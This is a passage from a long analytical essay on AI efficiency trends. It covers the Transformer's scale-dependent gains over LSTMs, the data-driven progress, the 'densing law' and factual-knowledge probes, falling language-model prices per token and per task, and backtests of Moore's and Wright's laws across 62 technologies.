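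Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs more computation than a Transformer by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77x at 2017 compute budgets.

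Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain that depends on scale, which came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the computation needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by a factor of 3.7 at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

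At that 2023 budget, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360x over the LSTM, which is 11.7 doublings. They express this gain as 2.1x a year, or a doubling every 11 months. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 8.5 of the doublings, or 72%. The Chinchilla correction adds 1.9, and everything else in their calculation adds 1.4. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x.

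Progress was much slower at small scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20x over the same 11 years, or one doubling every two and a half years. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32x in ten years. The common claim that AI software improves much faster than hardware may therefore hold only for developers with a lot of computing power.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments stop several orders of magnitude below the budgets of 2023 and small errors in the exponents grow over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% while keeping the fit at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also concede that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its disadvantage, since far fewer people have worked on making LSTMs scale. The exact total of 3,360x therefore deserves little trust, but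 the concentration of gains is more secure, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the progress in every variant they tried.

### Why no single doubling time exists

If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only its budget, increasing it each year, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still grow every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, points out that a study like that of Ho and Besiroglu's team would record this growth as continuing algorithmic progress, even though the developer's algorithm had not changed.

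The apparent doubling time follows from the exponent. If the advantage is proportional to C^p, and budgets grow by a factor G each year, the advantage doubles every

12 × ln 2 / (p × ln G) months.

The training computation of notable models grew about 4.1x a year. At that rate, with p at 0.39, the advantage over the LSTM doubles every 15 months. If training computation only doubled each year, the advantage would double every 31 months, and if training computation stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues give a growth rate of 63% a year, or a doubling every 17 months, for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models.

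Compared with ordinary Transformers instead of LSTMs, the same series has a 2x advantage at both the start and the end, so by this measure efficiency never doubles. Both results are correct. A doubling time for algorithmic efficiency therefore means little unless it is accompanied by the older method used for comparison and the growth in budgets.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives another example, based on the higher figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers whose budgets grew with the field, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate came mainly from the switch to the Transformer. A developer can make that switch only once, so the past rate is a poor forecast for developers with fixed budgets.

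A forecaster who extends the eight-month doubling also assumes, usually without saying so, that training budgets will keep growing fast or that someone will find another invention as important as the Transformer. Kurzweil at least makes the dependence on resources explicit in his equations.

Other gains may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found savings of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. In both, the savings grew with the budget, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x. If either study is right, the Transformer accounts for less than 72% of progress, but progress depends more on growing budgets. Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought also cites evidence that discarding low-quality text helps small models but eventually harms large ones.

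### Gains from data and later training

The main reply to Gundlach and colleagues is that they left out much of what developers have improved. They ran no experiments on data, and their study does not cover the later stages of training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of the measured gains. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks developers care about. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that it matters. Millidge sees signs that algorithms themselves began to matter more in 2025, including a new optimizer called Muon and DeepSeek's redesign of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier text.

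The newest experiment supports him, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes between the same years reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

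Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. If so, changing both should cut the computing needed by a factor of about 44, but they report a joint improvement of 1.57x a year, or only 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found in their experiments that the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate ones. Patel and Han's joint rate is a doubling every 18 months, much slower than any language-model estimate in the table. One reason is that both ends of their comparison use Transformers, so the largest single gain, the adoption of that architecture, had already happened.

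These results may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also argue that many changes to model design since 2019 were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot detect. Most of their later text collections are different selections from the same fixed archive of web pages, so developers cannot keep improving the selection indefinitely.

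Training costs give a rough check on the pace of algorithmic progress. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2's performance for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, halving about every nine months. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x of this, better learning algorithms for 5x, better use of the chips for 2.5x and better data for 8x. If this split is about right, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold, doubling every 16 months, the same pace that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

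These smaller figures all leave out the later stages of training, where recent progress has been fastest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining computation, though they also cost far more to run. Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and gains that depend on scale cannot easily explain this. His best guess for all stages combined is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, with an interval of about two months to a year. Developers publish too little about the computation used in the later stages for anyone to measure a trend there.

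## The size of model needed for a given ability

A model can take less computation to train without being smaller. Size, counted in parameters, determines how much memory a model needs and most of the computation behind each answer. For someone who wants to run a model that plays trivia on a laptop, its size matters more than how much computation its training took.

The best-known claim about model size is the "densing law" from a group at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.3 months. Kurzweil's latest doubling time for computing per dollar is almost five times as long.

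### How capability density is calculated

Capability density compares a model with a reference family. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 12/4, or 3. In general,

ρ = N̂(S) / N

where N is the model's actual size, S is its score, and N̂(S) is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach that score.

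Xiao and colleagues trained only small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and most models of that size do no better than guessing on the tests. They therefore estimated N̂ in two steps. They first measured how badly each small model predicted the correct answers and the reasoning behind them, and fitted this loss to the equation

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where D is the number of training tokens. They then used stronger models with up to 4 billion parameters to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. Two models with tens of billions of parameters also fell close to this curve. Running both steps backwards, with D fixed at a trillion tokens, turns any score into an effective size.

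When D is fixed, the term bD^(−β) remains however large N becomes, so the reference family has a lowest possible loss and a highest possible score. As a model approaches that score, its effective size grows without limit, and a tiny improvement on the test can look like an enormous gain in density. Density is undefined for any model that scores higher than the reference family can.

### The measured trend

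Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They used five tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Density rose from below 0.1 for Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, to about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B.

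They fitted a line to the highest density reached by each date:

ln ρ_max = At + B

With t in days, A is about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln 2/0.0073, or about 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is about 0.93 in the paper's summary and 0.912 in its main text. Either value is less impressive than it looks, because the line is fitted to a series of records, which can only rise.

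The later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

### What the law implies after a year

Suppose a model needs 70 billion parameters to reach some score today. With a doubling every 3.3 months, or 3.6 doublings a year, the size needed would fall 12-fold in a year, to 5.6 billion. With the later figure of 3.5 months, it would fall 11-fold, to 6.5 billion. After three years, the size needed would be 36 million parameters at the first rate and 56 million at the second.

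The three-year figures are hard to believe. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. This is only an illustration, but a tenfold reduction in three years means that the required size halves every 11 months, about a third of the speed the law requires.

The extrapolation also assumes that models of every size can reach the best density. The law tracks the densest models, which were small. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of its time but not one of the densest, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers can rarely afford to train such large models fully. A density record set by a 4-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't show that anyone can halve the size of a 405-billion-parameter model without losing ability.

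Developers also cannot keep finding more and better training text, the improvement that Xiao and colleagues consider most important. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Another tenfold increase would require about 150 trillion tokens, and Tsinghua University acknowledges that the supply of public text can barely keep pace with demand.

### Threats to the estimate

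Leaked test questions are a particular problem when measuring a trend over time. If newer models have seen more text that resembles the tests, their scores rise at any given size, and the method counts the rise as higher density. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this by testing only base models, but concede that many developers now include such text in the first stage of training. They also preferred developers' self-reported scores.

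Distillation alone doesn't explain the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their larger originals and found that all but one had lower density. However, the exception was Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models they mention, so distillation may have helped to set the record.

The period is short, just over two years even in the later version, and investment surged during it. On MMLU alone, density doubled every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and every 95 days afterwards. Kurzweil's full law predicts a shrinking doubling time, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the change partly to the extra investment, which fits his equations. But the later estimate of 3.5 months does not suggest that the doubling time kept shrinking.

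Density also makes sense only on tests where larger models score higher. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, report that medium-sized models did best on a security benchmark, although they compared only 12 models. On such a test, one score could correspond to two effective sizes.

### Testing stored facts

Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, argues that the densing law holds for reasoning but not for factual knowledge. Developers can fit a skill such as arithmetic into fewer parameters because one procedure covers many cases, but no procedure gives the year a particular town was founded. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits. Li cites experiments in which models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each date needs between two and five parameters, no matter how well the model is trained.

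Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, one in the third tier asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and one in the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask about little-known computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists require a model to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, which makes guessing difficult. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by reasoning. He assigned the tiers by putting the questions to six models of increasing capability, and the seventh tier contains those that none of the six could answer.

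Li ran the test on 201 models from 27 developers, leaving out 89 ambiguous questions. Among 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Extra reasoning before the answer added only 2.3 points on average. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. This design reduces computation, but apparently not the memory needed to store facts.

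To test the densing law, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Here β₂ is the monthly gain for models of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, 3.5 months of progress would add as much as doubling N, which is β₁ log₁₀ 2. Li's β₁ is 0.149, so β₂ should be about 0.149 × 0.301/3.5, or 0.0129 before rounding. He found 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Over the whole period, the law implies a gain of about 42 percentage points, compared with a fitted gain of about 4.

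This rules out a doubling every 3.5 months, but it doesn't prove that there was no progress. By the same formula, a β₂ of 0.0013 means facts per parameter double about every three years. At the top of the interval, they double every 14 months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's rate for computing per dollar. Li's claim that factual capacity "does not compress" is therefore stronger than his regression supports.

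Google's Gemma models are an example of the slow pace. The 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 scored 42.8% and 46.5%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 47.0%. By Li's fitted line, Gemma 4's extra parameters alone should have raised its score about a point above Gemma 3's.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

Li repeated the regression on scores that developers had published for four other tests.

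| Test | What it covers | Monthly gain at fixed size, in percentage points | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 | 10 |
| Li's probes | Facts from common to very obscure | 0.09 | 93 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.58 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 0.82 | 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1.99 | 30 |

The figure for his own probes differs from the 0.13 points above because he used a different set of models. With only ten models, the SimpleQA result is weak evidence by itself, but scores clearly improved fastest on the tests that need the most reasoning. A forecaster would find rapid doubling in density using GPQA Diamond but almost none using SimpleQA. Xiao and colleagues greatly understate this effect when they warn that the choice of test may cause "slight variations" in the growth rate.

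### How far to trust the probes

The first version of Li's study had serious flaws. Li has said that he produced it in about four days with AI coding agents and that nobody reviewed it. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code did not score answers the way the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models and changed the scoring in the revised version.

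The finding about time held when Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed the models that Li had used to set the tiers, and tried both scoring methods. In every case, the monthly gain stayed within 0.004 of zero.

Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a trend towards more cautious models could hide gains in knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because it declined to answer far more often. The regression does not include these closed models, but open models may have changed in the same way. But the first version of the study, which favoured cautious models by penalising wrong answers more than refusals, also found no gain.

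A harder problem is that developers may not be trying to store obscure facts. If they choose training text that improves reasoning and discard pages about minor rivers, the number of facts stored per parameter will stay flat even if the models have room for more. We can't tell from Li's data whether the number is flat because models have reached a physical limit or because developers aren't trying to raise it.

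Xiao and colleagues do not appear to have replied. Sturb and LawrenceC defend them in part, pointing out that the densing law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. That is a fair defense of the original claim, but not of using the law to predict the size of every kind of AI system.

### What this means for a trivia player

The densing law is most misleading for quiz machines. If it applied to trivia, by late 2026 a model with 5.6 million parameters would match Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with seven billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model could store less than three megabytes, whereas Watson's library held about a terabyte. On Li's fitted line, shrinking a model by the amount the law predicts for even one year would lower its score on his probes by about 16 percentage points.

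Most quiz questions are about fairly well-known things, so a player doesn't need trillions of parameters. Li estimates that models begin to answer common reference questions reliably between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and more specialised ones between 7 and 32 billion. A player that relies on memory alone would probably stop shrinking somewhere in that range, unless its owner accepted more wrong answers.

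A model can get around this limit by looking facts up, as Watson did. The library can then be stored on an ordinary disk, and the model only has to understand the clue, search for passages and judge which answer they support. Developers have been fitting skills like these into fewer parameters. Accuracy then depends heavily on the search, which also limited Watson.

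## The price of a given result from a language model

Most people who use a language model pay a company to run it, usually by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Smaller models, cheaper chips and better programs can all lower the price, but so can a price war. Price is therefore the broadest of the five measures of efficiency and the hardest to interpret.

### From $20 to $0.07

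The most quoted fall in price comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, defined as a score of 64.8% on the MMLU exam questions, cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of 286 (8.2 halvings) in 23 months, or one halving every 2.8 months on average.

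Stanford HAI says the fall took "approximately 18 months", but the dates it gives are further apart than that. Using 18 months gives a halving time of 2.2 months, which is about a fifth too short.

Epoch AI, whose data include the same two prices, also lists the steps in between.

| Date | Cheapest model so far at or above 64.8% on MMLU | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
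| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, updated | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

OpenAI's first price cut, three months into the record, accounts for 3.3 of the 8.2 halvings. If the record started in March 2023, the average would be one halving every 3.9 months. The price halved every six months between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell almost fourfold in the next two months.

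The servers for Watson, the quiz-playing system, cost about seven cents a question. If a clue and its answer take 100 tokens, a model priced at $0.07 per million tokens can answer for a ten-thousandth of that. That works out to the price halving every year since 2011, close to the pace Kurzweil assumed for computing. The agreement is partly luck, because the Watson figure leaves out electricity and staff, and the 100-token length is a guess.

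### Epoch AI's median of 50x a year

A buyer might care about many levels of performance besides GPT-3.5's on MMLU. Epoch AI studied six benchmarks and used each record score as a level. For each level, it took the models that scored at least that high and kept each one that was cheaper than all those released before it. If at least four models remained, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. Each price is an average that counts three input tokens, which the model reads, for every output token, which it writes.

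The fitted prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Prices halved every 3.8 months at the slowest rate, every 1.2 months at the fastest, and every 2.1 months at the median. When Epoch AI dropped the data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200x a year, a halving every 1.6 months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

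Three of the fits for GPQA Diamond show that a small change can alter the estimated yearly rate. All three end with Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored 53% and cost $0.12 in December 2024. The yearly rates below are calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices.

| Score required | First model to reach it | Starting price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | 40x |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $15.00 | 47x |
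| 53% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | $7.50 | about 900x |

The last row is based on only four models over seven months. Its required score is three points higher than the previous row's, and Epoch AI estimates the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at about three points. So raising the required score by no more than the measurement error changes the price decline from 47x to 900x a year. The 900x figure correctly describes those four prices, but it isn't a reliable basis for projecting another year of decline.

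### Price per token and price per task

Buyers want finished tasks, and a task's price has two factors:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

The number of tokens needed for each result has been growing. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and buyers pay for those tokens too. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower.

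If the price per token halves while a model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study for this reason. Among the other models, it found that the cost of running a whole benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token. Where the two rates differed most, one was 200x a year and the other was 400x.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models and priced whole test runs. They multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They discarded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the rest to

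log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, where they bunch together. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score.

| Benchmark | Fall in price per year | 90% interval | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 5.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 3.4 |
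| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 5.4 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. The software figure is compatible with no fall. They give three reasons why their rates are far below Epoch AI's: they count the extra tokens, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin later, after what may have been an unusually fast start.

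They also found that the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. In the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, and in the lowest by a factor of 1.7. At the slower rate, the price halves every 16 months, which equals Kurzweil's latest doubling time for computing per dollar. Prices fall fastest soon after an ability first appears, when only one or two expensive models have it, so a rate measured then is a poor guide to later years.

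### The rising cost of the best model

While the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If inference, the running of a trained model, becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The range of 3x to 18x is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

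Part of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. Cost made less difference on the mathematics and software tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers improved performance on those tests through extra training, which does not directly add to the cost of an answer.

Token counts are an even worse guide to cost for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million tokens per attempt and cost $234.63, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million and cost $105.08. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2%, only three points below Astra, and cost $52.12.

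Much of the difficulty comes from the mix of tokens. An agent sends the model the same material repeatedly, and sellers charge less for input they have already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that in one set of coding runs at low reasoning effort, this repeated input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and more than half of the spending. An average price that assumes three input tokens per output token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of this kind of work.

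Even for one model and one task, the price varies from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive run of a coding problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The difference between two runs can therefore be as large as one halving of the price.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) uses list prices from 6 October 2026. Depending on the model, a million input tokens cost between $0.06 and $10, and a million output tokens cost between $0.40 and $50. A basic data-analysis run cost $8.46 per task with Astra and $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM. Dividing the work among several agents raised the cost per task by an average of 1.7 to 4 times, depending on the group of models.

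A model priced at both of the highest rates would cost an average of $20 per million tokens on the three-to-one formula, the same as GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Developers have released much better models without lowering the price at the top of the market.

### How the time window changes the trend

Official statistics have difficulty accounting for new models sold at old prices, because statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product over time, and the price of an existing model seldom changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied the agencies' method to AI prices and found that they fell by only 9% a year. At that rate, prices would take about seven years to halve.

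Zhu then adjusted for quality, using 21,024 list prices from February 2024 to August 2026 and a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. The equation is

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where δ is different for each month. Because β accounts for the higher price of better models, the change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. This index fell by 52% a year, halving about every 11 months. That is much slower than the falls that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues measured, because Zhu tracked the whole market and they tracked the cheapest models.

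*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divided models by price tier and found similarly slow declines. Token prices halved every 13 months for economy models and every 19 months for mid-tier ones.

Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks go into the capability score. Six of them showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated fall in price slowed to 21% a year, and the halving time rose to almost three years. This happened because a price index uses the gaps between models' scores as well as their order, and the six old benchmarks had supplied much of the gap between generations.

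The choice of window length has just as large an effect. Zhu fitted the equation to one window of consecutive months at a time and linked the results into one series. With windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, the halving time of the token price ranged from 11 to 20 months.

Whether the estimated price per completed task rose or fell depended on the length of the window. Data on tokens per task covered only 17 months. With a seven-month window, the task price rose by an estimated 60% a year while the token price fell by 40%. The interval for the task price ran from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise, so the price may not have risen. With a 13-month window, the task price fell faster than the token price, but that estimate used only five monthly changes, fewer than the 12 that Zhu's rule required.

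Zhu treats the gap between the two rates as established but calls its size imprecise. Over the seven-month window, tasks became about 2.7 times as expensive relative to tokens each year, but the interval ran from 1.02 to 7, so it barely excluded no change. A forecaster could use the same data to report that tasks were becoming cheaper or more expensive, depending on the window chosen.

### Why a halved price is not doubled efficiency

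The price of an answer is the product of three factors:

price = calculations per answer × cost per calculation × markup

Better methods reduce the first factor, and cheaper hardware reduces the second. The markup is the ratio of the price to the seller's cost. It falls when rivals force a seller to accept a smaller profit, and it drops below 1 when a seller subsidises its customers. A company that cuts its markup from 2 to 1 halves its price, but its model still does the same work on the same chips.

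Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the three by looking at open models, which anyone can download and sell access to. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, so their price trend should mostly reflect technology. They divided that trend by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to methods. They attributed the faster fall in closed models' prices to competition. The calculation below repeats theirs with their published rates, but uses the trend for all models instead of the trend for closed ones.

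| Cause | GPQA Diamond, per year | AIME, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

Methods contribute about 3x a year on both tests, while the contribution of competition varies widely. This split is uncertain because closed models may have become cheaper faster than open ones through better methods, and the uncertainty in the two trends is larger than the gap between them. The 3x figure also depends on keeping only the models with the best combination of price and score. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

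Forecasters already use the 3.2x figure from GPQA Diamond prices as a measure of efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of efficiency progress and gives this one half the total weight.

Researchers disagree about how much shrinking profit margins contributed to the fall in prices. The venture-capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that open models had lowered prices by reducing profits throughout the industry, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the falls. Steady technical progress probably doesn't fully explain the fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance. At 3.2x a year from better methods and 1.4x from hardware, the price would have fallen less than 20-fold in 23 months, but it fell 286-fold. Technical progress may have been much faster in those early years, or the first prices may have been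 far above cost. Chips did not become ten times cheaper in the three months before OpenAI's first price cut, but outsiders can't tell from the price whether the company was using a smaller model, running its machines closer to capacity or accepting a thinner margin.

Zhu points out that large customers negotiate unpublished discounts and that these have grown, so the prices buyers pay have probably fallen faster than list prices. One model in Zhu's data launched at three different prices at once, one of them a temporary discount. Gundlach and colleagues saw some old models become more expensive when the cheapest hosts stopped offering them, although the models were no less efficient than before.

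Direct measurements of efficiency show slower progress than prices do. In the Stanford and Together AI tests of laptop-sized models, better models accounted for a roughly threefold gain in accuracy per watt. Gundlach and colleagues call this similar to their own result, but the threefold gain took two years and theirs is a yearly rate. Efficiency doubled about every 15 months according to the power measurements and about every seven months according to prices. Some difference is natural because the two studies used different models and tasks, but a forecast based on prices would still include twice as many doublings as one based on the power measurements.

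## How well steady trends have forecast other technologies

A doubling time helps a forecaster only if technologies tend to keep improving at their past rate. Computing is only one case, so it can't show whether they do. Researchers have collected cost records for dozens of other products, from transistors to beer, and measured how far forecasts based on past trends would have been from the actual costs.

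### A backtest on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly production figures and inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. The records cover 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to an early year and forecast the cost in later years, then repeated this from each following year. This backtest is harder to pass than fitting a curve to the whole record, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve to what happened later.

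They compared six formulas, in which B, m, w and s are constants fitted to each technology.

| Formula | Cost of one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | B × exp(−m × time) | Almost as good as Wright's, slightly worse far ahead |
| Wright's law | B × (total ever produced)^(−w) | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a one-year delay | As above, using last year's total | Similar to Wright's |
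| Goddard's law | B × (production this year)^(−s) | Worse a short time ahead |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Combines Wright's and Goddard's | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Combines Wright's and Moore's | Good fits to past data, very poor forecasts |

"Moore's law" here means any steady exponential fall in cost over time. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from the costs of making aeroplanes, and the usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

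Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so an erratic technology was a bigger risk to a forecast than the wrong formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

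Even the best formulas had large errors. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to solar data ending in 2009 and forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. With the typical error they expected, the range was 3 to 12 cents for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030.

These results support Kurzweil's confidence in exponential trends, though not his view that information technology is special. Computer hardware improved much faster than other products, but its costs followed the same kind of curve as the cost of beer. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence for his explanation that technology speeds up its own improvement, because products that aren't used to improve themselves can show the same pattern.

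### Why time and production are hard to separate

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time, while under Wright's law it comes from making things and stops if production stops. The two laws give nearly the same forecasts because production has usually grown exponentially as well, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

Suppose cost falls as exp(−mt) and the total ever produced, x, grows as exp(gt). Then t equals ln x / g, up to a constant. Substituting this into the first formula makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each of their technologies and found it closely matched the w they had fitted directly.

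Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. If a chip's cost halves every two years while the total ever made doubles every year, w is 0.5. If factories then start making the same number of chips each year, the total after ten years is about 8 times its starting value instead of 1,024 times. The cost falls by a factor of 2.8 over that decade under Wright's law, compared with 32 under Moore's law.

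Nagy and colleagues had too few examples to tell which law holds when production slows. Their backtest therefore supports extending a trend only while the industry behind it keeps growing at its usual rate. The estimates of training efficiency have a similar weakness, because part of the gain came from budgets that grew every year.

### How forecast errors grow

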